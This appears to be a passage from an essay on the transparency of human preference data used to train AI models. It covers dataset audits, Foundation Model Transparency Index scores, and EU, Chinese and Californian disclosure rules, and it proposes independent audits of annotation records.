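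Some of the rejected datasets are still useful for other questions. In one version of DICES, a collection of safety ratings, all 123 raters judged every item. DICES was rejected because one model wrote all the answers, so it can't be used to test whether different groups would rank models differently, but it can be used to test whether they disagree about safety. In an earlier analysis, Narayanan found that demographic groups in DICES differed in how readily they called an answer unsafe rather than in which answers they picked out. MultiPref wasn't among the 13, and would have fallen short of the three-person minimum because only two experts and two crowd workers rated each pair.

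Good records can also become hard to obtain. By August 30, 2026, SummEval's original host required a login, so Narayanan had to use a copy from another project. One repackaged version contains only average scores, so it can't be used to compare annotators.

An outsider can examine what preference data contains without knowing who produced it. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the public data from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. People had downloaded the data at least 109,200 times and used it to train more than 156 models. The researchers drew up seven categories of values from work in philosophy and related fields, and five of them sorted 6,501 texts by hand. On a trial set of 200 texts, the five reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, which is very high agreement for a judgment about values. The researchers then trained a language model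 on the labels and used it to classify all 338,704 texts. When people checked 500 of its classifications, 84% were right.

The hand-sorted texts fell into these categories:

| Value | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
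| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues also found unethical replies that annotators had marked as the better choice, which is a warning to anyone training on the data. The audit covered both the chosen and the rejected texts, so its percentages mostly reflect what the conversations were about and don't show that annotators cared little about justice. People probably ask chatbots for information more often than they discuss rights.

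Another weakness of the automated part is that the language model read at most 128 tokens of each text, or about 100 words. The two texts in a pair usually begin with the same conversation, so in longer texts the model may not have reached the replies that differed. A better test would compare the two replies directly and count how often annotators chose the one that showed more concern for, say, the user's well-being.

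Even that test wouldn't show whose values the labels reflect. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data, but the public files only pair a chosen text with a rejected one and don't identify the annotator. If the chosen texts tended to give one kind of advice, an outsider couldn't tell whether most annotators preferred it or just two prolific ones did.

### What do companies disclose?

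Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers' openness since 2023. The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gave ten developers an average of 17% for disclosures about data labour. Hugging Face scored 86% for BLOOMZ, a model built by an open research collaboration, while the other nine averaged about 10%.

The third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, has three questions about the people who produce training data. What are the developer's five largest sources of new human-made data? What instructions did those people receive? How does the developer pay them, where are they, and what protections do they have? These are among 12 questions about how developers acquire data, on which the companies scored as follows:

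| Company | Points out of 12 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 |
| Writer | 7 |
| Google, Meta | 4 each |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 each |

IBM therefore earned all three points on human-made data, OpenAI earned at most one, and xAI earned none, although xAI had a large salaried team. The scores cover 2025 models, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

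The Index awards points for disclosure rather than good practice, so a company can describe poor pay and weak protections and still earn the point. Some of the new information about labour in the 2024 edition came from companies stating that they used no human labour. In 2025, a developer could generally earn a point on any question by explaining that another company held the information and naming that company. An outsider might therefore learn which vendor to ask but nothing about its annotators.

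The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This doesn't prove that companies became less open, because 55 of the questions were new and only nine stayed the same. The evidence is clearer for Meta. Wan and colleagues found that it had stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), 30% of the companies the center contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

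System cards add little. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 card's passage on training data, which lists material from "data-labeling services and paid contractors", from users who had opted in, and from Anthropic's own work. The passage doesn't name the services or give the number of annotators, their qualifications or their instructions. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, a year later, does list three kinds of work that crowd workers did, including preference selection. Neither description would help someone investigate the epilepsy label.

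A developer could disclose much more about where its feedback came from without revealing anything about an individual. It could publish the number of annotators under each kind of contract, the share of medical labels that came from people with medical training, and how often reviewers reversed each group's labels. If reviewers had reversed 20% of nurses' labels and 3% of everyone else's, for example, outsiders could ask why.

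### Who sees the records that laws require?

The European Union, China and California all have rules that cover annotation, but only California's requires developers to publish a description of labelled data:

| Rule | What it asks for | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV, for high-risk systems | Where training data came from, how the provider selected it and, where relevant, labelling procedures | Authorities on request, and an outside assessor in some cases |
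| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI, for general-purpose models | The type and origin of training data, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it | The EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, while the public gets a summary of training content |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), Articles 8 and 19 | Clear annotation rules, training for annotators, quality assessment and spot checks | Regulators who inspect the provider |
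| China's standard GB/T 45674-2025 on annotation security | Security requirements for annotation tools, rules, staff and checking | The company and anyone who assesses it |
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of training datasets, including the types of labels used | Anyone, on the developer's website |

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to document its labelling procedures where they are relevant. Annex XI, which covers general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, doesn't mention labelling procedures. It does cover how providers obtain and select data, so a regulator could still ask how a developer obtained its preference data. But the developer might satisfy the wording with a sentence about paid contractors, and the public might not see it.

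China's rules deal with annotation most directly. Article 8 of the Measures requires providers to train annotators and check samples of their work, and Article 19 requires them to explain their annotation rules to inspectors. The 2025 standard, which took effect that November, adds more detail but is only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates. Under these rules, inspectors could catch careless work that a developer misses. The rules are less useful as an independent check on values. Annotation rules must comply with the Measures, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so even well-documented annotation might reflect the state's political views.

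California's law, which applied from January 1, 2026, gives the public the most direct access but requires little information about annotators. A developer could probably report that its labels were "preference rankings" without saying who ranked the responses or what instructions they were given. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston criticises Anthropic and other companies for not taking the law seriously. Judging by its style, Johnston thinks Claude wrote Anthropic's disclosure. Style is weak evidence of who wrote a text, and an AI-written document could still be accurate. A better test is whether the disclosure contains details specific enough for readers to check.

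### Could a trusted auditor see more?

Publishing every field would expose annotators. Replacing names with numbers gives little protection if annotator 4417 is also listed as a children's epilepsy nurse who speaks Welsh. A colleague who recognised the nurse could read everything the nurse had labelled, perhaps including judgments about abortion or a political party. The developer could publish only "nurse" and give the month of each label rather than the minute, but then an outsider couldn't check whether a specialist had handled an epilepsy question or whether anyone had rushed.

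Companies also want to protect their own information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic called information proprietary on 27 of the Index's 100 questions. Google warned that disclosures about training data and its sources could help attackers poison the data. Attackers could poison annotations as well as web pages. Someone who knew which vendor supplied a developer's medical labels could apply to work there and submit bad labels. Rivals could also learn from detailed annotation guidelines what the developer plans to build.

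These are good reasons to withhold some details, but not everything. Publishing the number of annotators or the share of reversed labels would hardly help an attacker. Anthropic and Google also cite security when declining to answer some questions, yet both describe their measures against model theft in enough detail to earn a point. IBM answered every question about data, labour and computing power, which shows a commercial developer can. It may have found this easier because it sells mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues found such companies considerably more open than those that sell to consumers.

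A trusted auditor could examine the full records and publish only the findings. The auditor, rather than the developer, would choose which labels to trace. The vendor would keep the list that matches annotator numbers to names and confirm the credentials of the people the auditor picked. If 300 randomly chosen labels all had complete and consistent records, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all labels had faulty records. A random sample might include no questions about a high-risk subject such as epilepsy, so the auditor should also take extra samples from such subjects.

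Developers rarely give third parties direct access to their training data, and at least 11 of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index earned no point for doing so. For high-risk systems, however, Article 74 of the EU's AI Act entitles the authorities to full access to the training data and documentation. Extending that power to the preference data behind general-purpose models would let someone outside the company check that data without making it public.

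Annotators should be able to contact the auditor directly, even though confidentiality terms normally stop them from discussing their work. A nurse who saw reviewers repeatedly reverse "safe" labels could then report this before the developer trained a model on the changed labels.
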